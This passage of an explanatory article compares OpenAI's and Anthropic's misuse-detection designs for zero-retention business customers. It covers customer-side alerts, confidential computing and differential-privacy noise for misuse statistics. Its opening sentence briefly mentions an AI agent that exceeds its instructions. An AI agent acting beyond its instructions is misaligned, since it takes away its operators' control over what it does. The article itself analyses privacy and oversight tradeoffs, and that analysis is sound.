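Sending alerts only to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen an employee's credentials or an AI agent has exceeded its instructions, but it would fail if the customer were the attacker. OpenAI's design handles that case better because OpenAI also receives a signal. Anthropic did not specify in its announcement what it would learn in such a case, though it offers the system only to organizations it considers eligible.

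### The case for leaving it with the customer

A developer that does not hold the content cannot leak it or hand it to a court. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because it never had their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company.

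That article's main objection applies to both new designs. Wherever the data is stored, software written by the developer has to decrypt and read it to find a pattern. The developer can therefore promise only that its employees cannot see the content, which is weaker than promising that its systems cannot.

These systems need a readable copy of the prompt for weeks, whereas under ZDR the prompt is deleted after the answer. The software's access is not entirely new, since a hosted model has to process every prompt anyway. When the article appeared, neither company had disclosed its criteria for unsafe activity or published an independent audit. A developer could widen those criteria without moving any data.

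Protected hardware could let customers check which program reads their records. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation provide stronger guarantees than a written policy and remove the need for people to read users' data routinely. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for this kind of infrastructure, also lists unsolved problems, including appeals and software updates. Updates are difficult because attackers change their methods, so the developer has to keep replacing the program that customers have checked.

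OpenAI has started to run the model itself on such hardware, and a small group of customers began testing this in November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Their prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, so OpenAI cannot read them. Any software that looks for patterns in those conversations would also have to run inside protected hardware, or OpenAI would regain access to the text. Users would still have to trust the chip maker and the hardware, whose protections researchers have repeatedly broken.

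Even if the system is perfectly sealed, an alert with a category and a severity identifies an account as suspect, so the developer would again hold the kind of list of suspect accounts that LDP is meant to prevent.

### Consumer accounts follow other rules

Both new systems are for eligible business customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the June rule changed nothing for people with Free, Pro or Max accounts, because Anthropic already kept their prompts and responses. OpenAI's ZDR does not cover Free, Go, Plus or Pro accounts.

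The developers can therefore already link a consumer's conversations, subject to their retention rules and the user's settings. This makes it easier to find attackers who use ordinary accounts.

### Adding noisy totals

Noisy totals could supply some of the information that a developer loses when customers review their own alerts, such as how many alerts were correct. Each customer could answer "was this a real case?" through the 0.75 spinner, at an ε of about 1.1 per alert. With 10,000 reviewed alerts, the developer could estimate the share of real cases with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. If the share were 8%, that would be precise enough to show that the detector needed work. The estimate is useful despite the noise because the question is asked only about alerts, among which real cases are fairly common. The noise hides the verdict on a single alert, but a company that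 answered for hundreds of alerts would reveal its overall rate.

The same method could support public reports on how common misuse is. A bank may not want to admit that somebody used its account for an attack. Suppose 2,000 companies each report once, through the spinner, whether they confirmed at least one case in the past year. If 200 had confirmed a case, the published estimate would be 200, give or take 39. A company's "yes" would raise the probability that it had a case from 10% to 25%, so the company could still plausibly deny having one. If only ten companies had a case, the noise would hide them, and the companies would need a method such as secret sharing, which would reduce the error to about two.

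The developer already holds the records for consumer accounts, so it could add noise centrally before publishing a count. At ε = 1, a count such as the 832 accounts that Anthropic studied for malicious cyber activity would typically change by one or two. Readers would learn almost as much from the noisy count as from the exact one, but somebody who already knew 831 of the accounts could not use the noisy count to confirm the last one. The count would still include only misuse that the developer had detected.
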